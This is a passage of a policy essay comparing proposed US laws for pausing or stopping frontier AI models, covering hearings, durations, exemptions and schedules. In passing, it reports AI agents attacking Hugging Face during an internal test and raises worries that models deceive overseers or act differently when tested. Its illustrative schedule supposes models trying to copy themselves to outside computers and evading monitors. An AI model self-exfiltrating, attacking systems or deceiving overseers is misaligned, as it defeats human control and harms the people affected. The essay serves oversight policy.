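- **Day 0:** The order takes effect.
- **Day 10:** The company's time to request a hearing runs out.
- **Day 40:** If the company asked on day 10, Commerce must have held the hearing and ruled.
- **Day 45:** The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it.
- **Day 134:** A final order issued on day 44 lapses after 90 days unless the secretary renews it.
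- **Day 224:** A full 90-day renewal ends, and the secretary can renew again.

A company can shorten the provisional order by asking for a hearing early, because the order lapses on day 45 or seven days after the ruling, whichever comes first. If the company applies on day 1, Commerce must rule by day 31, and the provisional order ends by day 38. If Commerce has not ruled by day 45, the order lapses and Commerce cannot issue a final one. It also cannot issue another provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different. By contrast, an FDA hold on a drug trial stays in place until the FDA lifts it.

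At the hearing, the secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but the bill does not define that standard. The company gets to see all the information behind the order, which Anthropic did not get to do in June. But the secretary who issued the order also rules on the challenge or chooses the officer who hears it.

Renewals have fewer safeguards. The secretary must make a new written finding based on current facts, but the company gets no new hearing, and the bill does not limit the number of renewals. Even Washington State's lenient renewal clause for local moratoria requires a hearing each time.

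### Court review and penalties

Section 8 bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until the secretary issues a final one, except on a claim that the law or the secretary's authority is unconstitutional. The June controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. A provisional order that short would probably end before a judge could hear a challenge on other grounds. The public might not learn of it, because the secretary is only required to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order. Congress would get a copy of a provisional order within three days.

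A company can challenge a final order only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within 10 days. The order stays in force unless the judge suspends it. The judge applies the "arbitrary or capricious" test, the same test that companies used to challenge the first deepwater drilling pause.

Violating an order can cost up to $10 million, and each day counts as a separate violation. A willful violator faces up to 10 years in prison. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. Without that rule, a company could alter the model slightly and release it under a new name.

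Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This might not prevent another directive like the one in June. Lutnick's letter cited possible use by foreign military intelligence, and a future secretary could argue that this is a reason other than catastrophic risk.

The power to stop models covers more companies than the warning system does. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, outside verifiers who conclude that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary does not have to act on the warning. Only developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must hire a verifier.

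The secretary must also consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security before making the finding, but does not need the under secretary's agreement. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the under secretary would also write rules, license verifiers and review incident reports. An office with that much work might have little time to prepare a technical assessment in an emergency.

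### The November revision

The deadlines above come from the July text of the bill. On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised version, in which the clearest change concerns state law. The July text would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reports that the revision would override only weaker state laws, to create a "federal floor".

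The bill may have lost its Republican co-author, Obernolte, because of the change. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan was still talking to him in early December, but that he had not formally joined the new version. That version would still let the government block dangerous models.

### A pause until a new department is ready

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538), from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause a whole class of development. It would stop companies from training, modifying or fine-tuning systems above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says the pause would last until a new federal agency was running and had set clear rules and review processes. *Legislation to control AI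 is promising, but we need the whole world* (Kyler, 2026) calls this agency the Department of Artificial Intelligence.

The sponsors' summary gives no end date and lists no exemptions. If Congress never funded the department, the pause would continue even if researchers had solved the safety problems that led to it. A president who liked the pause could prolong it by leaving the department without a leader, while one who disliked it could staff the department quickly and issue weak rules. By contrast, New York's pause on cryptocurrency mining expired automatically after two years, although the state had not finished its study.

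Without an exemption, the limit on fine-tuning could also block safety work. Developers fine-tune models partly to make them refuse dangerous requests, so a company that found a fault in an existing model might not be allowed to fix it.

The bill would also permanently ban artificial superintelligence, and the sponsors' definition of it could make the temporary pause almost irrelevant. The definition covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Today's frontier models solve complex, multistep problems expertly and independently, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The department could reasonably conclude that the ban covers some models already on the market, and it would then have to supervise their destruction.

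People who broke the pause or the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced closure. Developers would need a much clearer definition to know whether they were breaking the law.

### Shutdown orders, approvals and waiting periods

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would give the emergency power to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) instead of Commerce. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. DHS would first require companies to keep a working means of shutting down their systems. Perez found that such a means was missing in most of the AI agent incidents that could in principle have been stopped, so the requirement could be more useful than another legal power.

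Companies would have 15 days to report a serious incident. DHS could make the company slow the system down or turn it off after consulting Commerce and the intelligence agencies. A company that defied an emergency order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

The bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. According to Broadband Breakfast, if a company offers a system to others, the bill covers it only if the company earned at least $500 million from it the year before. A new model has no earnings from the previous year, so Fable 5 might have been exempt when the government stopped it three days after its release.

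The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced it, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not cover a similar breach.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Officials could keep a model off the market without ordering a stop, but the danger is that they could do so by never answering the company. A deadline would prevent this if, as with new drug trials, a company could go ahead when officials didn't answer in time.

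Two other proposals would require testing or approval before release. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit their models to a Department of Energy testing program, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan would require federal approval for high-risk systems and make AI companies obtain a charter that needs reapproval every 10 years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the plan is a framework she has not introduced as a bill.

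The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a dangerous model. It would also let CAISI, Commerce's testing body, require a company to limit how fast its models gain capabilities and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. A strict enough limit would amount to a pause, so it would need the same safeguards as an emergency order.

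Under Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico reported on in October, the Commerce Department could not stop a model itself but would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to do so, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The bill's harm threshold is close to the FRONTIER Act's, but the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Senate negotiators have also discussed involving federal courts when the government wants to block a model, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

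Anthropic has an obvious interest in this rule after the June directive, but a judge would probably have demanded the evidence that Lutnick's letter left out. However, the judge would have to rely on a forecast. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no disclosed incident has yet caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. A cautious judge might wait for stronger evidence until it was too late to prevent the harm.

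On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop an even more advanced one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026). Companies could presumably keep using their older models for that work, so the wait would slow research without stopping it. The delay would be most useful if evaluators had to finish specific tests before it ended. Amodei also proposed independent testing, with government power to block unsafe models.

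### The procedures compared

In this table, "silent" means the bill's text has no such rule, and "not reported" means only that the sponsors' summaries and press coverage do not describe one. The FRONTIER row is based on the July text.

| Proposal | Trigger | Decider | Hearing | Duration | Renewal | Exemptions | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | Before the order unless too urgent, and again on request | Up to 45 days, then 90 | Any number, up to 90 days each, with new findings | Silent on hardship, but an order can be partial | Federal court, after a final order |
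| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (pause) | The law takes effect | Congress | Not reported | Until a new department has rules | None needed | Not reported | Not reported |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A serious incident or threat of catastrophic harm | DHS | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Cheaper or lower-earning systems; incidents in structured tests | Not reported |
| MONITOR Act | A planned release | New Commerce regulator | Not reported | Until approval | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
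| SAFE AI Act, emergency power | Serious and immediate danger | Commerce Secretary | "Due process", with no details reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk of mass harm from three causes | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | In court, with no details reported | Not reported | Not reported | Dangers from other causes | A judge decides first |
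| Amodei's waiting period | A powerful new model | Automatic | Not reported | 60 to 90 days | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

### One company's model or a whole class

When the government stops one company's model, the dispute is mostly about facts that the company knows well. The company should see the evidence, get a prompt hearing before a neutral decision-maker, and be told what it must fix for the stop to be lifted. Section 8 provides most of this, but the first neutral decision-maker is a judge who may not hear the case for six weeks. Public notice is less important here and could help attackers exploit a flaw before the company fixes it.

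A pause on a whole class of development depends on general questions, such as how much computing power makes a model dangerous. The government could not hold a separate hearing for every developer, and the Constitution does not generally require one. Instead, developers and the public need published findings, a chance to comment, an end date and a schedule for writing the rules. The pause also needs exemptions, because it stops companies whose projects may be harmless. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act identifies the work required during the pause, but its sponsors' summary gives no deadline for finishing it.

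An order against one company also lets its competitors catch up, and officials could use such an order to punish a company they dislike. Under section 8, the secretary could come close to a general pause by issuing orders to every leading developer. But each order would need a finding about that developer's own model, much as Judge Feldman wanted the government to assess individual oil rigs.

### Objections and replies

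President Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate to regulate and prosecute technology companies. He encourages "self-policing", and that month he signed an accord with the largest AI companies that AP reports relies largely on voluntary measures such as safety audits. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, replied that "no industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Trump is right that the government can already stop a model, as it did in June, but the law it used did not guarantee Anthropic a hearing or set an end date.

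Industry groups worry about companies having to follow different rules in each state. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, warned that such differences could cost smaller businesses the most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). In July, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors addressed both concerns by promising a single national standard and heavier duties only for the largest developers (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*). Trahan's revision weakens the promise of a single standard because companies would still have to follow stricter state laws.

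Amodei objects that a general pause is infeasible and could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Casar responded to Amodei's proposal by saying that the country "must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". Casar's bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls against the development of superintelligence in other countries. These efforts would address Amodei's concern only if they worked, and the sponsors' summary does not make the American pause conditional on them.

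Safety advocates, by contrast, worry that the government would act too late. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI, supports the FRONTIER Act but wants officials to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. The bill's loose definition of "imminent" might allow this, but a secretary who fears losing in court may not rely on it. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, conceded that the bill was "not perfect" but argued Congress needed one that could pass.

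The SAFE AI Act's limits on growth in capabilities would allow earlier action, but most of the act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this far too long given the pace of AI progress. The emergency power would be available almost immediately, so for more than a year officials might be able to halt a model in a crisis but not require the tests that could prevent the crisis.

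Kyler, who runs an environmental group in Georgia, doubts that shutdown rules can work if AI systems deceive the people overseeing them. A legal order cannot control a model that has copied itself to computers its developer cannot reach. An order could still work earlier, while the developer controls the computers running the model, which is a good reason for the rules to cover internal use as well as public releases.

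### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

None of these proposals had become law by early December:

- **FRONTIER Act:** The House sent the July version to committee, where LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer, But None Has Reached the*. Trahan is promoting her revision.
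- **AI Kill Switch Act:** It is in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants a vote before this Congress ends.
- **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act:** Sanders and Casar have introduced it, but neither chamber has passed it.
- **MONITOR Act:** Schiff announced it around the beginning of December.
- **SAFE AI Act:** Its sponsors released a discussion draft, dated December 2 by Targeted News Service, but have not formally introduced it.
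- **Anthropic's draft and Amodei's waiting period:** Nobody has introduced either one as a bill.

Bills that have not passed when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Lieu will join the House leadership, which may help his bill reach a vote.

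Trump could still veto any of these bills. To override a veto, Congress needs two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Even if all the Democrats voted to override, they could need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor so far.

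## Fitting the safeguards to AI development

Legislators wrote most moratorium laws with buildings in mind. A building stays in one place, takes months to put up and usually needs a permit. AI training generally needs no permit, runs on computers that can switch to other work, and produces a file that a thief could copy. The usual safeguards can still work, but nearly all need changes.

Suppose Congress let a federal agency pause the training of every model above 10²⁶ computing operations, the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

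| Safeguard | In a pause on building | In a pause on AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Written findings | Cite applications, traffic or water supply | Cite test results and registered training runs |
| Notice and hearing | One public meeting | A public session on scope and closed sessions on company evidence |
| Provisional order | Stops new approvals | Stops training and sets the cut-off date at once |
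| End date | Months to years | About 90 days at a time |
| Work plan | Studies and drafting | Experiments, with guaranteed access to models and computers |
| Renewal | New findings | New tests on current models |
| Existing projects | Depends on permits or spending | Depends on the kind of work and its size at the cut-off |
| Hardship exemption | Depends on the owner's loss | Depends on public need and low risk |
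| Court review | Often after the pause ends | Within weeks |

The hardship exemption is a poor fit for AI because a developer's lack of money does not make a dangerous training run safer. A better model is the US pause on virus research, which allowed exceptions for urgent public need. A small developer in financial trouble could instead get an early hearing.

### Knowing what to pause

A town council can see what a pause would stop by reading its permit applications. An AI agency would need a substitute, such as a rule that developers confidentially register any training run above the threshold 30 days before it starts. Registration would give officials a specific event to cite in a finding. Amodei's proposal for mandatory risk assessments before training, which Common Dreams describes, could serve the same purpose.

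Registration would also let outsiders check that a pause is real. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day training begins.

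Computing power is a crude measure of danger. OpenAI has instead proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity, although they came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training, so a pause that covered only initial training would have missed most of that progress.

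Perplexity has the same limitation, and scores are hard to compare between companies because each divides text into pieces differently. A computing threshold is still useful for deciding who must register, since a developer can calculate how much computing it will use before training starts, but the finding of danger should rest on tests of what models do.

### Which work could continue

AI developers have no permits that could give them vested rights, so Congress would have to decide what to exempt.

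| Activity | What an exemption would protect | Risk it would leave | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run under way | Time and money already spent | A dangerous model could be finished within weeks | Save the work and stop |
| Planned run | Contracts and staff plans | The whole next generation of models | No exemption |
| Fine-tuning | Repairs and customers' adaptations | Large gains from later training | Allow repairs up to a computing limit |
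| Internal use | The company's ordinary work | AI help in building a stronger successor | Allow, except for research on more capable models |
| Deployed model | Existing customers | Harm from a model already in use | Allow, unless an order covers that model |
| Safety research | The work needed to end the pause | Other research under a safety label | Allow registered projects |

A developer that stops a training run loses less than a builder who abandons a half-finished frame. Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and the state of its training, from which the run can later resume. The developer loses time, and perhaps its lead, but keeps the work. If it finishes the run, it will have a complete model that others could steal. The case for exempting a run under way from a moratorium is therefore weaker than the case for exempting a half-finished building.

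Fine-tuning needs its own limit. The FRONTIER Act's threshold counts the original training run and later substantial modifications together, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would cross it after a substantial modification using another 2 × 10²⁵. During the pause, developers could not substantially modify a model already above the threshold, even to repair a fault. The agency could allow repairs that use up to, say, 1% of the original computing, and require permission for larger ones.

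Exempting all internal use would be risky because a paused developer could use its existing models to prepare a much better training run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents raised their success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours from 23% in March to 46% in October, though people still direct the research. Internal use can also cause harm directly. According to Perez, about 700 OpenAI agents in an internal test attacked Hugging Face in July.

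Safety research is the hardest exemption to police, because the same experiment can make a model both easier to control and more capable. Anthropic has adopted a voluntary 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, but safety, security and alignment work is exempt. Tech Trenches objects that the company decides which work counts. A register of exempt projects, each with a stated question and a computing limit, would let an outside evaluator check whether the work qualifies. The evaluator would still have to make some difficult judgments, as zoning boards do.

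### The rush before and after

If Congress announced that a pause would start in 60 days, developers would have a reason to begin training before their data and safety plans were ready. They could also enlarge a run already under way. The agency can prevent most of this by announcing the pause and setting the cut-off on the same day. If it exempts any run, it should limit that run to its registered size, or the developer could expand it as Greenidge expanded its mining.

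This works only if the agency already has the power to act. While Congress debates a law granting that power, everyone can see a pause coming, and a cut-off in the bill would restrain only companies that expect it to pass.

Another rush can follow the end of a pause, because developers can prepare for it while they wait. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and needs 120 days for a training run. During a 180-day pause it receives another 100,000 chips. If twice as many chips halve the training time, the run finishes 60 days after the pause ends, on day 240. Without the pause it would have finished on day 120, so the 180-day pause delays the model by only 120 days. The developer can also use small experiments during the pause to find better training methods, then apply them when it ends.

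A ban on buying chips would prevent stockpiling, but developers also need chips to serve customers and test safety. Letting developers resume training in stages would be less disruptive. For the first 60 days after the pause, for example, they could train models using up to 2 × 10²⁶ operations, with larger runs allowed later. That limit is also a restriction, so it needs its own end date. Finke adds that a known expiry date lets companies all lobby governments over renewal at the same time.

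### How quickly the evidence dates

Zoning studies usually stay useful for years, but evidence about AI may be outdated within a few months. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons double about every 3.6 months.

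If that continues for *t* months, the time horizon grows by this factor:

2^(*t* ÷ 3.6)

| Time | Doublings | Growth | Growth if the doubling time is 10% longer or shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 0.8 | 1.8 times | 1.7 to 1.9 times |
| Six months | 1.7 | 3.2 times | 2.9 to 3.6 times |
| Two years | 6.7 | About 100 times | About 67 to 170 times |

These figures show how fast evidence would go out of date if development continued elsewhere. They do not predict how far a paused developer would get, because the trend comes from companies that kept training new models. The two-year figure also depends on the trend holding for a long time.

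The 10% range comes from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), which reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

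METR's tasks are also tidier than real work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that agents do much worse when graders judge their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from internal company data that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. OpenAI's figure, he finds, has grown much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted, so evidence about real work may stay current for longer than the table suggests.

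An agency should therefore not write a single curve into law. But the calculation supports short renewal periods. Even on METR's trend, the time horizon would less than double between decisions made 90 days apart. Over two years, California's limit on zoning pauses, it would double more than six times.

### Hearings when the company holds the evidence

Neighbors can check a building site by visiting it, but outside inspection of an AI training run depends heavily on the company's cooperation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on such cooperation. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). They saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).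 They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, mostly because of help from AI.

Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers could therefore see how much they had to take on trust, but they still could not check the conclusion. Access remains voluntary. thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators placed inside the companies are getting less than the promised employee-like access because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

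An agency would need different procedures for different secrets:

- **Closed sessions** suit trade secrets. Each developer could explain its training methods to the hearing officer without competitors in the room. The threshold, the exemptions and the length of the pause affect everyone, so the agency should discuss them in public.
- **Cleared counsel** suit classified evidence. Lawyers with security clearances could examine it for a company that may not see it. But a lawyer may miss a technical mistake that an engineer would spot, so the government should also clear a few of the company's engineers, and tell the company at least the gist of the case.
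- **Public summaries** should give the finding, the kind of evidence behind it and whether the conclusion depends on anything removed. The hearing officer should write them, because both the company and the agency have reasons to leave things out.
- **Independent evaluators** could inspect original records and repeat the tests. This is better than relying on a company's own risk report, which thezvi thinks a developer could easily game.

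Good evaluators are scarce. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of OpenAI's policy proposals, finds that most of what such a system needs does not exist yet, including institutions to assess models. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers hire an evaluator to review their tests and publish the result. An evaluator that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient, so the agency could assign evaluators and pay them from a fee charged to all developers.

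The agency should have to prove its case, but it cannot if the developer withholds the evidence. Perez proposes giving authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to that evidence. An order should also require developers to keep their logs and checkpoints from the first day. If a developer refused to hand over a record, the hearing officer could assume that the record would have supported the agency.

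### An illustrative schedule

Suppose government testers find that two developers' models sometimes try to copy themselves to outside computers. Both developers used a new training method that their competitors are adopting. The agency publishes this summary:

> Two models tried to copy themselves to outside computers in 12 of 3,000 tests. We suspect the cause is a training method that several developers use. We have removed one intelligence report and a description of the method. Our finding depends on the description, which the hearing officer will examine, but not on the report.

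The pause then follows this schedule:

| Day | What happens | If it does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agency issues a provisional order. Developers save checkpoints, stop covered runs and preserve records. | Training continues |
| 3 | Developers or their cleared lawyers receive the evidence. | The hearing officer can lift the order |
| 14 | An officer from outside the agency holds the hearing. | Developers can ask a court to lift the order |
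| 21 | The officer rules and publishes a summary. Developers can then go to court. | Developers can go to court without a ruling |
| 45 | The agency issues a final order with full findings and a funded work plan. | The pause lapses |
| 105 | Evaluators report on the work. | The agency must explain the delay at the renewal hearing |
| 135 | After a new hearing, the agency renews the pause for 90 days, based on new tests and progress on the work plan. | The pause lapses |
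| 225 | Congress decides whether to extend the pause. | The pause lapses, with one possible 30-day extension |

The 30-day extension would be automatic if independent evaluators certified by day 215 that an irreversible danger remained. Officials could not grant it themselves, so they could not use it to cover their own delays. At any stage, the agency would have to lift the pause within a week if evaluators showed that the concern was unfounded or that developers had a reliable way to prevent the danger. If the danger was real, training would resume in stages. The agency could also let a single developer that had solved the problem resume early.

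**The danger proves unfounded.** At the hearing on day 14, an engineer shows that the testing software had sent the models a warning that their server was about to fail and a request to save their work elsewhere. The officer keeps the order in place while evaluators correct the test. By day 30 they have run 3,000 new trials and seen no copying attempts. The true rate of such attempts is therefore probably below 1 in 1,000, provided that the trials resemble real use and the models do not behave differently when they recognize a test. The agency lifts the pause on day 33.

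The mistake would still cost a developer about $158 million if 100,000 chips, at $2 an hour each, sat idle for 33 days. The loss would be smaller if the developer used the chips to serve customers or do exempt research. Without the early hearing, the faulty test might have gone unnoticed until the agency prepared its final order.

**The danger stays unresolved.** In this version, the models still try to copy themselves in 4 of the 3,000 corrected trials, and nobody knows why. On day 45 the agency issues a final order with a work plan to reproduce the behavior in small models, try other training methods and measure how often monitoring software catches an attempt.

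By day 105, researchers have reproduced the behavior, and the monitors catch nine attempts in ten. The agency renews the pause on day 135 because the work has progressed but one attempt in ten would still succeed. One developer abandons the suspect method. After evaluators test its smaller models, it resumes training up to 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and the evaluators inspect its checkpoints along the way.

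The other developers want to keep the method, and on day 215 the evaluators certify that its danger is unresolved. The pause continues to day 255 while Congress debates. If Congress extends the pause, the new law sets another end date. If Congress does nothing, those developers can resume, although the agency can still stop a model that shows the behavior.

### Too slow for an emergency

An order to stop training a dangerous model should take effect before any hearing, because the model could otherwise finish training in the meantime. Under the schedule, developers stop on day 0 and contest the order afterward. If a judge later finds the order unlawful, training can resume from the checkpoint, but a court cannot retrieve a model that thieves have already copied.

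The objection is stronger when a model is already acting in the world. Hugging Face stopped the July attack without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. During those four days, even an official with unlimited power would not have known whom to order to stop. Perez therefore proposes requiring a working means of stopping an agent at every point where someone could halt it, along with emergency powers over the infrastructure the agent runs on. Companies would have to build and test these controls in advance, since a legal order can take hours even without a hearing.

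### Development moves abroad

A pause might lead American companies to move their training abroad. It might also let foreign developers catch up, which is partly why *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) opposes one.

A company could not easily avoid a 90-day pause by building a data center abroad. The record pace that Finke cites is four months, and the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt data center allows 12. But the company could rent existing computers abroad much sooner. The pause should therefore bind American developers wherever they train their models, as well as anyone who trains models in the United States. A developer could still move its headquarters and staff abroad, but few would do so because the pause would likely end before they finished moving.

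Foreign competitors are a more serious problem. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. The schedule's first renewal ends on day 225, a little over seven months after the start. If Chinese developers kept their pace, a pause that bound only American companies could use up the whole lead by then. A 45-day provisional order would use up about a fifth of it. According to thezvi's summary of his essay, even Amodei thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and thezvi believes the lead allows more delay than Amodei thinks it does.

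The size of the lead also depends on security. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing American models. If so, American companies are training models for their competitors, and a pause spent on better security could protect the lead. According to Amodei in The Straits Times, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems during its recent delay. Wiblin also argues that stricter export controls on chips would strengthen the American position in treaty negotiations.

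These replies work for a pause of months. A pause of years would need an agreement with China. Without one, the danger would remain and American officials would have less influence over it. The agency should have to address foreign progress at each renewal, using current evidence. But a rule that ended the pause automatically whenever a competitor caught up would let the least cautious developer determine how fast everyone else moves.

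### Lapse when the harm is irreversible

If Congress fails to act, the schedule lets the pause end while the danger remains. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call for a global halt until researchers have justified confidence that development can resume without catastrophic risk. They think this could take decades. If they are right about the size of the danger, the simple model of the default supports a halt that continues unless someone ends it.

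An agency can claim irreversible harm without much evidence, and could use that claim to keep the pause in place indefinitely. The schedule therefore gives evaluators, not the agency, the power to trigger the last extension, and limits that extension to 30 days. The agency keeps its power over individual models after the pause lapses, but that power helps only if someone notices the danger in time.

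Anyone who shares Barnett and Scher's view of the risk will find this protection too weak, but a longer temporary pause would not fix that. If Congress is persuaded that safe development may be decades away, it should pass a lasting ban with exit conditions, after the fuller debate that a permanent rule deserves. The greater risk is deadlock, in which most members want to extend the pause but never get to vote. Congress could reduce that risk by writing a fast-track procedure into the original law, as it has done for trade agreements. The procedure would require both chambers to vote before day 255 and prevent a minority of senators from ending the pause by delaying the vote.
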